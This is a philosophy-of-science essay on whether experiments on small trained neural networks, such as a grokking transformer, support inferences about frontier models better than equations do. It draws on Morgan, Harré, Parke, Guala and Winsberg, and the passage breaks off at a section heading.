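# Does a small trained network share the "stuff" of a frontier model? The materiality-of-experiments debate applied to neural networks

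## Inferring from a small trained network to a frontier model

Since the early 2000s, philosophers of science have disputed whether experiments support stronger conclusions than models do, and whether the reason is that experiments use the same material as the thing being studied. A chemist's sample, for example, is made of the same stuff as the chemicals outside the laboratory, while an equation is not. The dispute grew up around computer simulation, which resembles experiment in some respects and theory in others. A similar question arises in AI research. Very few organisations can train frontier models, the most capable general systems of the day, and much of what researchers believe about them comes from experiments on far smaller networks or from mathematics about idealised ones. If the philosophical case for experiments is sound, it ought to bear on how much researchers can learn from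 each of these sources.

### Networks and their training

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through layers of simple connected units, loosely inspired by the brain's neurons. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. Weights make up most of the network's parameters, which are the numbers set by training. The architecture, which is fixed before training starts, specifies how many layers there are, what each layer does, and how the units are connected. Most leading general-purpose models use an architecture called the transformer. Its distinctive part, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), is an "attention" mechanism that gives more influence to the parts of the input that matter most for the current step, such as the words most important to a sentence's meaning.

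Training begins with random parameters. The training program runs the network on examples, measures its error as a single number called the loss, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form the rule is θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)), where θ is all the parameters, L is the loss, ∇L is its slope with respect to each parameter, and η sets the size of the step. For a language model, the examples are mostly text, and the task is to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Developers call this long first stage pre-training. In a shorter second stage, called post-training, they refine the model with chosen examples and rewards for desirable outputs.

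We need experiments on neural networks because nobody writes their final parameters by hand. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list the ingredients of a deep learning system as architecture, data, task and learning rule, and point out that all of them are visible to the person who runs the training. She can record every weight at every step. But the ingredients interact in so many dimensions that she cannot predict the finished network's behaviour from them.

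### Why researchers study small networks

Researchers experiment on small networks largely because frontier models cost so much to train. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars, and pre-training alone occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A controlled experiment needs at least two such runs. To test whether extra mathematical text improves a model's reasoning, for example, a researcher would have to train the model once with the text and once without it, then compare the results.

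König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, make this ideal experiment precise. They call everything a developer controls in training (architecture, data, random seeds and so on) the training recipe, ψ. The effect of a change *a* to the recipe on an outcome *y* is then

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ],

the average outcome with the change minus the average outcome without it. Since no one can afford to measure this at frontier scale, researchers train what König and colleagues call proxy models, which follow a scaled-down version of the same recipe with orders of magnitude less computation.

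Researchers also study small networks because companies often keep the data, and even the number of parameters, of their best models secret, which leaves outsiders with no frontier model to examine. Small networks are also easier to examine thoroughly. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes mechanistic interpretability as the field that tries to explain how networks work by uncovering their underlying causal mechanisms. Researchers in this field can hope to account for nearly everything a small network does, but they cannot yet hope to do so for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

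### Object, target and validity

*A tale of two methods* (Winsberg, 2008) illustrates philosophers' useful terms for this situation with an example of two physicists studying how a pair of fluids interact at supersonic speeds. One uses a tank of fluid containing simple solid shapes and bubbles of gas, with a mechanism that sends a shock wave through it. The other uses the theory of fluid dynamics to work out an algorithm for the class of flows she is studying, then runs it on a computer. Both vary the speeds, densities and geometry, and search the resulting images of the flow for patterns.

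Winsberg points out that both physicists want to know about the jets of gas that form when matter falls towards a black hole, although it is natural to say that the one with the tank studies nature and the one with the computer studies a model. Neither has a black hole available, so each works on a stand-in. The tank differs from such a jet in scale, composition and many other ways, and so does the computer.

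The *object* of an investigation is what the researcher intervenes on and observes, and the *target* is the system, or class of systems, that she wants to learn about. The tank and the computer are objects, and the gas jets are the target of both. Object and target often differ in science. Mendel bred peas, for example, and people drew conclusions about inheritance in animals and humans. When someone studies a particular frontier model to learn about that model, the object and target are the same, so no inference from one system to another is needed.

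When a researcher studies one object to learn about another, the investigation can go wrong in two places. A result has *internal validity* when she has learned something about the object she studied, without interference from problems such as a leaking tank or a bug in the code. It has *external validity* to the degree that what she learned also holds for the target. For example, a physicist who uses shock waves in a tank to study black holes may measure the waves perfectly and still be wrong about black holes.

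The terms internal and external validity also apply to experiments on neural networks. Suppose newer models with a new architecture score better on some test, but their developers also changed the training data in the same years. Anyone who credits the architecture has a problem of internal validity. A controlled experiment on small networks avoids this problem because the researcher can change the architecture and keep the data fixed. She then has to show that the result holds for large models, which is the problem of external validity. König and colleagues call a scaled-down recipe ψ′ externally valid for a given change and outcome when τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ′), meaning the change has the same effect in the small model as in the large one.

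That equation is stricter than Winsberg's standard. He requires only that the findings about the object be relevantly probative about the target, and a small model can meet that standard without producing the same numbers as the large one. For example, the best learning rate (the η of the training rule) usually falls as models grow. A researcher who knows how it falls can still work out from small models what a large one needs, as König and colleagues themselves note. It therefore seems better to treat external validity as a matter of degree and to include effects that change with size in a known way.

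Such predictions have had mixed success. König and colleagues cite a case in which developers accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from proxies trained with a thousandth of the computation. They also cite several studies in which the regularities behind such predictions held only while the mix of training data stayed the same. Work on small models cannot by itself show that their results carry over, so somebody has to train a larger model and check.

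### Stand-ins for a frontier model

The term "small network" covers objects that have little in common. The alternative to all of them is to reason from equations without training anything. Three kinds of stand-in for a frontier model need to be distinguished.

Among small trained networks, transformers trained on text are the most similar to a frontier model. The largest of these are proxy models with, say, a billion parameters, trained on a sample of the data that a developer intends for the large model. The smallest are miniatures like the one in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), a very small transformer trained only on translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, Dante's *Commedia* and the *Communist Manifesto*. The paper claims no realism for this model. According to the paper, the model is useful because researchers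 can observe and enumerate every quantity in the theory and compare it with the theorems. Tests of the same predictions on commercial models have to rely on indirect measures.

A tiny network built to answer one research question is much further from a frontier model. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied what happens inside a network when an ability seems to appear all at once. They trained a single-layer transformer to do addition modulo 113, which works like arithmetic on a clock with 113 hours. Judging by its dimensions, the network had somewhat more than 200,000 parameters, about a millionth as many as a model with hundreds of billions. It trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums, going through them 40,000 times. It soon got every training example right but failed on the other sums. After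 around 10,000 passes, its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100 per cent, a delayed jump that researchers call "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues then examined the trained network's internals and found that it represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds numbers by composing rotations. For an input pair *a*, *b* and a candidate answer *c*, it computes terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)) at five frequencies *w*, and these waves reinforce one another only where *c* is the right sum. Deleting the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while deleting the other 95 per cent improved it slightly. Once the researchers understood the mechanism, they could track its development, and they found that it had built up gradually, well before the jump. The jump came while the pressure in training towards small weights was removing what the network had memorised.

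This small network is a transformer trained in a fairly standard way, but in other respects it is very different from any frontier model. Its training data contained no sentences, and it went through the same few thousand examples tens of thousands of times, whereas König and colleagues describe pre-training on text as typically a single pass through the data. Yet *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) presents it as a case study in how networks acquire algorithms during training. That may be right, but it needs a supporting argument, as does the physicist's inference from the tank to black holes.

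The remaining stand-in is an abstract mathematical model, a set of equations about networks from which a theorist derives results without training anything. A well-studied example is the deep linear network. An ordinary network has a nonlinear step between its layers, such as setting negative values to zero. Without those steps, the network reduces to a product of matrices, f(x) = W_L ⋯ W_2 W_1 x. Such a network is very limited in what it can compute, but its weights still follow a nonlinear path in training, and a theorist can solve for that path exactly under suitable assumptions about the data and the starting weights. Simon and colleagues describe the classic solution, which Saxe and colleagues published in 2014. In it, the network learns the components of its task one after another, the strongest first, often with sharp transitions between them. This result also offers an explanation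 of why abilities might arrive in jumps, supported by a mathematical derivation.

Another way to make the equations tractable is to let the number of units in each layer go to infinity. In the version that is easiest to solve, the weights and internal representations hardly move during training, although the output changes a great deal. Simon and colleagues consider this a serious defect, because real networks do change their representations as they train, and a model that leaves this out often overestimates how much data a network needs. Other infinite-width limits include these changes but are harder to solve. A theorist always has to leave out something of this kind to get a solution, whereas a trained network contains whatever its architecture and training put there, including things nobody thought of.

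The small networks are only imperfectly analogous to the tank used by Winsberg's physicists, and the equations to the computer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) defines a computer simulation, in the narrow sense, as a program that explores the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model step by step. The physicist's program does this with equations for fluids, and no fluid flows in her machine. A small transformer also runs on a computer, but so does the frontier model it stands in for, and training it did not require equations for frontier models. Much of the dispute is about whether this makes the small transformer like the tank.

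### Warrant as a likelihood ratio

To compare a trained network with a set of equations one needs a common measure of how much each tells us about the target. *Inferential warrant* will mean here how strongly a result about the object justifies a belief about the target, and a likelihood ratio expresses it:

P(result | target has the property) / P(result | target lacks it).

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the object's result is if the target has the property in question than if it does not. For example, the property might be that abilities which appear suddenly in frontier models rest on mechanisms that training built up gradually, and the result might be what Nanda and colleagues found in their one-layer network. If they were equally likely to find it whether or not frontier models have this property, the ratio is 1 and the finding is no evidence about frontier models.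 The further the ratio rises above 1, the more the finding supports the belief that they have the property, while a ratio below 1 counts against it. By Bayes's rule, the odds of the belief after seeing the result should be the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio. The ratio therefore measures the strength of the evidence separately from how plausible the belief was to start with.

A failure of either kind of validity moves the ratio towards 1. A result produced by a programming error would have appeared whatever frontier models are like. So would a genuine result that depends on some peculiarity of small networks or of modular addition. The ratio can be high only if what happens in the small network depends on something that also affects what happens in the frontier model.

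A theorem can also have a likelihood ratio, but the probabilities must be those of someone who knows the set-up and has not yet seen the outcome. The theorem follows from its assumptions whatever a frontier model does, but before the derivation a theorist may be unsure whether a deep linear network will learn in stages or smoothly. She may also think stages more likely if real networks learn in stages than if they don't, because she expects the equations to capture something about real networks. In that case the theorem has a likelihood ratio above 1, which can be compared with the ratio for an experiment.

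Suppose a theorist and an experimenter ask the same question about frontier models and reach the same answer. They have worked with equal care and made no mistakes, and their stand-ins for the frontier model are equally simple. The experimenter's is a trained network with the same general sort of architecture and training procedure as the frontier model, and the theorist's is a set of equations. Mary Morgan argues that experiments have an advantage because they share the stuff of the world. If her argument extends to networks, it favours the experimenter. With all else equal, should the trained network get a higher ratio than the equations?

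## Morgan's argument that experiments share the stuff of the world

The argument comes from the philosophy of economics. Morgan (2005), in *Experiments versus models*, thought that economists were too suspicious of laboratory experiments and too ready to believe that modelling is the best way to do economics. But she also thought experiments and models had much in common. Researchers assemble both from bits of theory, observations, analogies and the habits of their field, and both can outlive their original purpose. Economists also use a model like a laboratory, by changing one assumption, leaving the others alone and seeing what follows. Because models share these features, Morgan attributed the advantage of experiments to their materials.

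### The premises

Her reasoning has four steps:

1. An experiment replicates a part of the world in that part's own materials.
2. A model represents the world in other materials, such as equations or diagrams.
3. An inference from an object to the world is stronger when the two share the same stuff.
4. So experiments have greater epistemic power than models, meaning that they put researchers in a better position to learn about the world.

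In Morgan's argument, the materials of an economy are people and their economic decisions, so unlike an equation, an experiment in which people trade has the right materials. A machine that represented flows of money by flows of water would also lack them, even though it is physical. By the same reasoning, a small neural network does not satisfy step 1 merely because it runs on real chips.

One of Morgan's examples is a classroom market that the economist Edward Chamberlin set up in the 1940s. Chamberlin gave each participant a card with a reservation price, which is the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept, and let them bargain in pairs. He took the prices from a supply-and-demand model, so the same market existed both as equations and as a room full of people. Suppose, for illustration, that buyers want Q = 100 − P units at price P and sellers offer Q = P units. These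 are equal at P = 50, so the model predicts that 50 units will be sold at that price.

Morgan uses a table to compare how the two methods are built, how they control the market, and how they demonstrate a result. The theorist controls the market by assumption, so buyers are impatient only if she writes impatience into the equations. Chamberlin could control his market only through its design and physical arrangements, such as the cards and the bargaining rules, and his participants brought their own impatience. The theorist deduces her result, here in two lines of algebra, while Chamberlin had to let people trade and record what they did. He found a lower average price and more sales than the model predicted.

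The row on inference to the world matters most to Morgan's argument. The theorist has to show that her assumptions describe actual buyers and sellers closely enough, which Morgan calls problems of "realism". Chamberlin faced problems of "validity", because people may bargain differently outside a classroom. Morgan considers this a much smaller difficulty, because an experimenter is at least observing some form of real economic behaviour.

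In the table, models have the advantage for inference to theory. A mathematical theory of markets is made of the same material as a mathematical model, but not the same material as a room of bargaining people. So Morgan thinks it helps when the object matches whatever the researcher wants to learn about, not that people are better material than equations in general. A deep linear network on paper would then be a good object for learning about the mathematical theory of deep learning. Whether a trained network is a better object for learning about frontier models is still an open question.

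She also claims less for shared materials than the word "stuff" might suggest. They make inference to the world, in her phrase, "possible if not easy". An experimenter may still have recruited unusual people, or imposed rules that no real market has. Nor does she say that models teach us nothing about the world, only that inference from them is much harder. Morgan (2012), in *Model Experiments?*, a chapter of a later book, goes on treating work with a model as a kind of experiment, and inference from the model's small world to the real one is part of that work. Her claim is therefore comparative. In terms of the likelihood ratio, an experiment should get a higher ratio than a model of the same target, but its ratio may still be low, and the model's may be well above 1. (She has another argument for experiments, which is that their results can "confound" researchers by defying all existing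 theory, but it does not depend on this one.)

### Harré's two kinds of apparatus

Step 3 is the one that needs defending, because it isn't obvious why having the same stuff should make an inference stronger. For this, Morgan relies on a 2003 chapter by the philosopher of science Rom Harré, who distinguishes instruments from apparatus. *Equipment for an Experiment* (Harré 2010) explains that an instrument, such as a thermometer, detects or measures something in nature, while a piece of apparatus, such as a laboratory colony of fruit flies, models a natural process in a form that is easier to study.

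Harré calls the fly colony a domesticated version of a natural system. It is simpler and more regular than a wild population, and geneticists can manipulate it more easily, but it still consists of flies. He says that such apparatus permits strong *back-inference*, his term for reasoning from the laboratory object to the world outside, because the same kind of material systems and phenomena occur in both places.

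Other apparatus combines with the world to produce phenomena that do not exist in that form in nature. Harré calls these combinations Bohrian complexes, after Niels Bohr. Morgan mentions the particle phenomena that physicists produce at CERN and Harré's example of a loaf of bread, which takes a mill and an oven to make from wheat. Inferring back from a Bohrian complex to nature is much harder.

Métraux and Frisch (2020), in *Some critical remarks on the epistemology of functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI)*, give further examples. They count laboratory rats with an exceptional memory or a tendency to fear as domesticated, since such rats could in principle have developed without human help. Pure sodium, however, does not occur in nature, and the chemist Humphry Davy obtained it only by applying electricity to sodium compounds. Métraux and Frisch put brain scanners in the same class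 as pure sodium. A scanner surrounds the head with a magnetic field tens of thousands of times stronger than the earth's and records the signals that protons emit in response. They conclude that we cannot directly infer from these data what brains do outside the scanner, because it is not clear from the outset how much the apparatus contributes.

These examples are a problem for Morgan's use of Harré. Davy's compounds contained sodium, as common salt does, and the brain in the scanner is alive. The materials match, yet back-inference is hard because matter can do things in an apparatus that it does nowhere else. Harré justified strong back-inference by saying that both the same material systems and the same *phenomena* occur in the laboratory and in the wild, but Step 3 keeps only the materials. Harré (2014), in the later *New Tools for Philosophy of Chemistry*, warns against assuming that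 whatever an analysis produces was already a component of the substance. He applies the warning even to electrons as parts of atoms, though one need not go that far to see the problem.

Morgan is aware of some of this. She says that "much hangs on" whether economic experiments count as domesticated, and that the line between Harré's kinds is not well defined. For instance, Harré counts fly colonies as domesticated even though they contain mutants that could not survive in the wild. In-vitro fertilisation might count as domesticated until doctors combine it with certain gene therapies. One could repair step 3 by requiring that the stuff behave in the object as it does outside. But experimenters often want to find out how the stuff behaves outside, so they cannot always check this requirement before drawing the inference.

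Harré's distinction needs some adjustment for artificial neural networks, which do not occur in nature. The nearest equivalent of the wild is a frontier model as developers ordinarily train and use it. The small transformer that learned modular addition showed a delayed jump in accuracy. If nothing similar happens when a large model trains on text, the jump is like Davy's sodium, because the apparatus brought out something the material can do but does not do in the wild. Researchers would still have learned something about what transformers can do, but they would have much less reason to believe that frontier models do it.

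### Parke's objection from a single experiment

Parke (2014), in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, accepts that shared material often helps but denies that inferential power increases with it in general. Her main evidence is one experiment from which biologists have drawn two very different inferences.

In February 1988 Richard Lenski's group founded twelve genetically identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single cell and let them evolve in identical flasks. The populations passed 50,000 generations in 2010. After 10,000 generations, the mutation rate had risen about a hundredfold in three of them. Nobody expected this, since most new mutations are harmful and a well-adapted population in a constant environment should benefit little from more of them.

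The biologists traced the rise to mutator alleles, gene variants that interfere with how a cell corrects errors in its DNA. Sometimes a beneficial mutation arises in a cell that already carries a mutator. These bacteria reproduce without mixing their genes, so the cell's descendants inherit both, and the mutator "hitchhikes" to high frequency as the beneficial mutation spreads. The biologists inferred that the same process might produce high mutation rates in disease-causing *E. coli* and *Salmonella* outside the laboratory.

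Lenski and his colleagues also used the flasks to study the pace of evolution. In one population the average cell size stayed level for 300 generations, grew by more than 25 per cent over the next 100, and then stayed level for another 300. They attributed such steps to rare beneficial mutations, each of which spread quickly through the whole population. They suggested that the same process might explain cases in the fossil record where long periods of little change alternate with short bursts of it, but only if the population had used up its existing variation in fitness and beneficial mutations were rare enough to occur one at a time.

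According to Parke, the inference about mutation rates depends at least partly on shared material. The *E. coli* in the flasks belong to the same species as the *E. coli* in a patient, and *Salmonella* is a close relative, so it is reasonable to expect the same mechanism in all of them. The fossil inference instead concerns any populations that show a certain pattern of change, live in a constant environment and have rare beneficial mutations, whatever the organisms are made of. The researchers base it on how mutations spread through populations, not on the physiology or ancestry of *E. coli*.

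Parke's case shows that shared material can support an inference from an object to one target without supporting an inference from the same object to another, though she does not judge which inference is stronger. How well an object supports an inference therefore depends on the target and the question as well as the object.

She also asks how finely we should read "the same kind of stuff". If it means the same chemical elements, almost every experiment in biology passes, because living things all consist of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and a few others, but almost no experiment passes if the object and target must be identical. She thinks the most reasonable reading is that the object belongs to the same category as the target, at a level fine enough for the purpose. A chemist's uranium sample meets this standard perfectly for questions about uranium. A mouse is a worse match for a human being,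 and a plastic mouse is a worse match still for a mouse. This scale works for the flasks and the pathogens, but it gives no clear answer for the fossils, because the researchers did not specify their target as a kind of organism.

Both inferences have counterparts in neural network research. A developer who relies on a proxy model reasons roughly as the biologists did about pathogens. Someone who concludes from a network trained on modular addition that sudden abilities generally rest on gradually built mechanisms makes an inference closer to the one about fossils. She identifies her target by how it develops, so it is less clear how the shared transformer parts support her conclusion.

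### Replies on Morgan's behalf

A defender of Morgan can object that the Lenski case makes the wrong comparison. Parke holds the object fixed and changes the target, whereas Morgan's thesis compares an experiment with a model of the *same* target. The relevant question is then whether we can learn more about the fossil record from the flasks than from equations. A theorist could derive, without any bacteria, that rare beneficial mutations spreading one at a time will produce change in steps. But she would have to choose how often such mutations occur and how much they help, while in the experiment both are properties of the bacteria. The experiment shows that at least one living population meets the conditions for stepwise change. This advantage is real but modest, because the experiment doesn't show whether the populations in the fossil record met those conditions too.

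Parke does have other cases that make the right comparison. Chemists know enough about bonding to calculate how replacing one atom with another will change the angle of a bond in a familiar molecule, and an experiment would cost more without giving them better knowledge of the angle. In another case, Thomas Keller and colleagues wanted to know which evolutionary processes cause simple models to mispredict the fitness of populations with high mutation rates. They used a simulation and did not claim that it resembled any biological system. Living bacteria would probably have served them worse, because the fittest genotypes are much harder to identify in a flask.

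Step 4 therefore fails as a claim about all experiments and models. Parke agrees that chemists first learned about bonds from experiments, but that doesn't answer her objection, which is about which method would tell them more now.

The defender might instead argue that how finely to read "the same stuff" depends on the research question. Harré allows this, since he says that the richness of back-inference depends on how researchers weight similarities and differences according to their interests. For the fossil question, the relevant stuff might be populations that reproduce, mutate and undergo selection, and the flasks contain such populations. But so does Avida, a program Parke describes in which self-copying "digital organisms" compete for a computer's resources. If Avida has the relevant stuff, a simulation can have it too, and step 3 no longer favours experiments. The premise is then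 reduced to the undisputed claim that inference is stronger when the object resembles the target in the respects that matter.

I think the best defence of Morgan's argument appeals to ignorance, and Parke grants most of what this reply needs. We know little about how a new combination of drugs will act in the human body, so she would trust tests on mice over a computer simulation of the body, and tests on human volunteers over both. A researcher in this position cannot list all the causes that affect the outcome. A simulation includes only the causes its makers put in, whereas a sample of the target contains its causes whether or not anyone has thought of them. If the object studied lacks a cause that matters, its likelihood ratio moves towards 1, and a sample is less likely to lack one. Shared stuff is therefore a good guide when we know little, a weaker claim than Morgan's but one compatible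 with all of Parke's cases.

Researchers who study frontier models cannot calculate a trained model's behaviour from its architecture and data, so they are more like the drug tester than the chemist with the bond angles. That gives them some reason to prefer a small trained network to a set of equations. The strength of that reason depends on whether the unknown causes of a model's behaviour come with its architecture and training procedure, as the unknown causes of a drug's effects come with a human body. In one respect, a small network may be more like the mouse than the human volunteer, because it lacks any cause that arises only at large scale.

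## Guala's distinction between material and formal similarity

The defence of Morgan that appeals to ignorance relies more on causes, known and unknown, than on stuff as such. Francesco Guala, a philosopher of the social sciences, had already put causes at the centre of his account in 2002. He proposed that in an experiment the same material causes operate in the object and the target, while in a simulation the two correspond only in abstract form.

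Guala developed the idea from a 1969 book by Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer. According to Durán's *Grados de Materialidad y Simulaciones Computacionales* (2009), Guala was arguing against a simpler view, that scientists use "simulation" to mean an experiment they don't quite trust. His counterexample is STRATAGEM, a program that helps geologists understand how layers of rock form. Geologists can use it successfully only if they are already very confident that the relations in the program correspond, at some level of approximation, to those in the rock, so they are hardly expressing doubt when they call it a simulation.

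### Water waves and light waves

Guala also describes a tank of water that stands in for light. If light is a wave, then it and the water both obey the wave equation named after d'Alembert,

∂²u/∂t² = c² ∂²u/∂x²,

where u is the size of the disturbance at place x and time t, and c is the speed of the wave. For a long wave in shallow water, u is the height of the surface above its resting level, gravity pulls the surface back, and c depends on the depth. For light, u is the strength of an electric field, and c depends on the electrical and magnetic properties of whatever the light passes through. A researcher can therefore watch waves cross in the tank and infer where two beams of light will reinforce or cancel each other. But the forces and the media are different, so different processes produce the same pattern. Guala classes the tank as a simulation of light, along with programs such as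 STRATAGEM, although no computer is involved. Someone who studies light with an actual beam of light is doing an experiment.

Winsberg restates the proposal so that "experiment" and "simulation" each describe a relation between an object and a target. The tank can then be both a simulation of light and an experiment on waves at sea. This is useful for neural networks, because a small transformer might share the relevant causes with other small transformers but lack some of those at work in a frontier model.

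### What each researcher has to know

Guala concluded from the distinction that an experimenter does not have to describe the causes that her object and target share. Chamberlin, for instance, did not need to know how his participants decided what to offer. Someone who simulates a market has to write that process into the program, and running the program will not correct any mistakes in it.

Guala says that a person running a simulation must know "the relationships describing the behavior" of the target. Winsberg agrees that simulators and experimenters need different knowledge but thinks this condition is too strong, since someone who knew all those relationships would have nothing left to investigate. For example, the wave equation relates the acceleration of a liquid's surface at each point to the curvature there, but a researcher has to solve it for a particular tank to find out where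 the crests will be in ten seconds. She needs to know how to build a good model of the target, which is still far more than an experimenter needs to know, and the computer works out the behaviour.

Neural networks fit this contrast awkwardly. A frontier developer knows the training rule exactly but cannot find out what parameters it will produce without a lot of computation. She is like a physicist who has the right equations for a flow but no computer large enough to solve them.

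Guala also allowed for mixtures of the two methods. Suppose economists want to study how companies bid for oilfields. They can recruit real bidders but can't supply a real oilfield, so they use a random number to represent the unknown quantity of oil. The modular-addition network could count as such a mixture, with a real transformer, a real training procedure, and sums in place of text. Durán objects that the real and simulated parts of a study don't always separate neatly. In a flight simulator, the pilot and the simulated aircraft continually respond to each other. Training is similar, because each update depends on both the data and the current weights. It would be difficult to say which part of the network's delayed jump in accuracy came from the transformer and which from the sums.

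### Hesse's older contrast

Before Guala, Mary Hesse (1963) had divided the analogies that scientists reason from into material and formal ones, but she drew the distinction differently. Nappo (2021), in *Close encounters with scientific analogies of the third kind*, sets out two conditions for a material analogy in Hesse's sense. Researchers must be able to recognise the similarities between object and target before anyone makes the argument, and they must have reason to expect the same kind of causal relations in both. An inference from a vaccine's effects on mice to its effects on people meets these conditions if mice resemble us in the features of the immune system that produce the response.

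In a formal analogy, the items on each side merely correspond one to one. Temperature in the theory of heat corresponds to voltage in the theory of electricity because the two quantities have similar places in their equations, though they are otherwise nothing alike.

A material analogy in Hesse's sense doesn't require shared matter. She thought there were material analogies between sound and light. Anyone can notice, without a theory of waves, that an echo resembles a reflection and loudness resembles brightness. By Guala's test, however, sound, like water, is not the same stuff as light, so a study of sound waves meant to teach us about light would be a simulation.

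Nappo argues that some good analogies in science fit neither of Hesse's classes. In 1877 Francis Galton tried to explain why the spread of inherited traits in a population stays almost the same across generations, although offspring vary. He designed a machine in which a bell-shaped heap of pellets falls through sloping chutes, which move each pellet towards the centre by a fixed proportion of its distance, and then through rows of spikes, which scatter the pellets again. If the heap starts with a standard deviation of 10, the chutes reduce this to 6, and the spikes add independent scatter with a standard deviation of 8, then the new heap again has a standard deviation of √(6² + 8²) = 10. In general, if the chutes multiply each distance from the centre by r and the spikes add scatter s, the spread settles at s/√(1 − r²). Galton inferred that inheritance includes a similar pull towards the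 average, which he called reversion.

Pellets and children have no relevant material causes in common, so by Guala's test the machine only simulates heredity. But Galton started from a real resemblance. The pellets and the populations each keep a stable spread, which anyone could have observed without his theory. The link between reversion and a stable spread is statistical and holds for both. Guala's class of formal similarities therefore includes Galton's machine as well as much weaker pairings, such as temperature and voltage. Some inferences from small neural networks resemble Galton's. For example, the inference from modular addition to sudden abilities in general may rely on a general fact about how learning curves behave, and not on any cause peculiar to transformers.

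### Silicon and gallium arsenide

Winsberg thinks Guala's proposal fits his two physicists well. The tank, like a jet of gas, contains fluids of different densities moving past each other, and the computer doesn't. But engineers who design tiny silicon devices often simulate them first on a computer whose processor is also silicon, so some of the same material causes are at work in the object and the target. By Guala's definition, this ought to make the study something like an experiment. Yet the shared silicon doesn't support the inference from the simulation to the device, because the simulation would run equally well on a processor made of gallium arsenide, another semiconductor.

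Any two physical things are alike in some of their material and different in the rest, so Guala must have meant that the *relevant* similarity is material. Winsberg's substitution suggests testing relevance by replacing the shared feature with something else and seeing whether the result changes. By this test, the chips that run neural networks are irrelevant, because a small transformer and a frontier model would each compute the same function on another make of processor, apart from small rounding differences. Researchers could also test features that look more important, for example by training a network with a different architecture on the same sums. If accuracy still jumped after a long delay, the transformer architecture would not be what makes the finding about the jump carry over to frontier models.

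### Experiments that cannot fail

The word "relevant" creates a new difficulty. If a study is an experiment only when its object actually shares the relevant causes with the target, then no experiment can fail because its object lacked them. The researcher would instead discover that she had never done an experiment. This would make "experiment" what philosophers call a success term, like "know", since nobody can know something false. Winsberg objects that "experiment" and "simulation" are not success terms, because scientists do carry out experiments and simulations from which they learn nothing about their targets.

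He adds that researchers might be unable to tell whether they were doing an experiment or a simulation. Galileo argued that a weight dropped from the mast of a moving ship lands at the foot of the mast, and that a weight dropped from a tower on a rotating earth would likewise land at the foot of the tower. A critic could doubt that the same causes are at work on a moving ship and a rotating earth. He and Galileo could then agree about where the weight on the ship landed but disagree about whether dropping it was an experiment. Similarly, a researcher who trains a small transformer to learn about frontier models might not find out whether she had done an experiment until somebody trained a large one.

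This is a good reason not to define experiments as Guala does, but his claims about inference survive it. Galileo and the critic really disagree about how much the ship tells them about the tower, and a likelihood ratio can express that disagreement. Let s be the probability that the object and target share the relevant causes. Suppose, for simplicity, that if they do, the object shows the result exactly when the target has the property, and that if they don't, the object shows it with probability q in either case. The ratio is then

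[s + (1 − s)q] / [(1 − s)q].

With q = 0.5, the ratio is 19 for someone who puts s at 0.9 and about 1.2 for someone who puts it at 0.1. Galileo could therefore see the ship as strong evidence while his critic saw it as almost none, and neither would first have to decide what to call it. The formula also works for a theorist's equations, if s is the probability that the equations include the relations that matter. Morgan's claim is then that shared material usually makes s higher.

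### Formal similarity between things

Winsberg's deeper objection is to formal similarity. He is puzzled by the idea that two concrete things could be formally similar in themselves, because one can always find some formal correspondence between any two sufficiently complex things. For example, we can pair the hours of a day with the houses in a street of twenty-four, matching the coldest hour to the first house, the next coldest to the second, and so on. "Colder than" then corresponds to "nearer the start of the street", so the street has the same form as the day's temperatures, but nobody could use it to forecast the weather.

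Winsberg thinks that when physicists say a tank of fluid is formally similar to a black hole, they must mean that their best models of the two have similar mathematical structures. On his account, formal similarity holds between descriptions, which people have to choose.

One could try to keep formal similarity as a relation between things by requiring that interventions on each side have corresponding effects. If someone disturbs the water at one end of the tank, the disturbance spreads as the wave equation predicts, and so does a flash of light. Rebuilding a house has no effect on the temperature at any hour, so the street and the temperatures no longer qualify as similar. This requirement rules out arbitrary pairings, but researchers still have to decide which quantities to pair, normally by consulting their models. Winsberg is therefore at least right about how anyone comes to know of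 such a similarity.

The tank and the black hole are his own example, and Nappo and Cangiotti (2025) deny in *What's so special about black hole simulations?* that the similarity between them is merely formal. Stephen Hawking predicted in the mid-1970s that black holes emit radiation. His derivation has a weak point, because tracing the emitted light back towards its origin leads to wavelengths so short that physicists no longer expect his equations to hold. In 1981 William Unruh imagined a fluid that speeds up until it flows faster than sound, so that sound waves cannot escape, just as light cannot escape from a black hole. The sound obeys the same equations as the light, and a calculation like Hawking's predicts that the fluid radiates sound.

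Nappo and Cangiotti think the fluid is informative because it has a weak point of the same kind. The equations treat it as continuous, which stops being accurate at wavelengths shorter than the distance between atoms. If the radiation appears anyway, as many tests suggest it does, a breakdown of the equations at short wavelengths need not prevent it. Experts can recognise this physical similarity without assuming that Hawking was right, so the analogy is material in Hesse's sense, although Guala would still call the fluid a simulation. Nappo and Cangiotti accept that the analogy gives Hawking only modest support. That support also depends on something similar happening to a black hole at short wavelengths, which is expected but which no one has been able to observe.

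The case weakens the claim that formal similarity provides poor evidence. A researcher whose object shares only equations with the target may know other things about the target that give her more reason to trust the equations or show where they are likely to fail.

### Parker's repair

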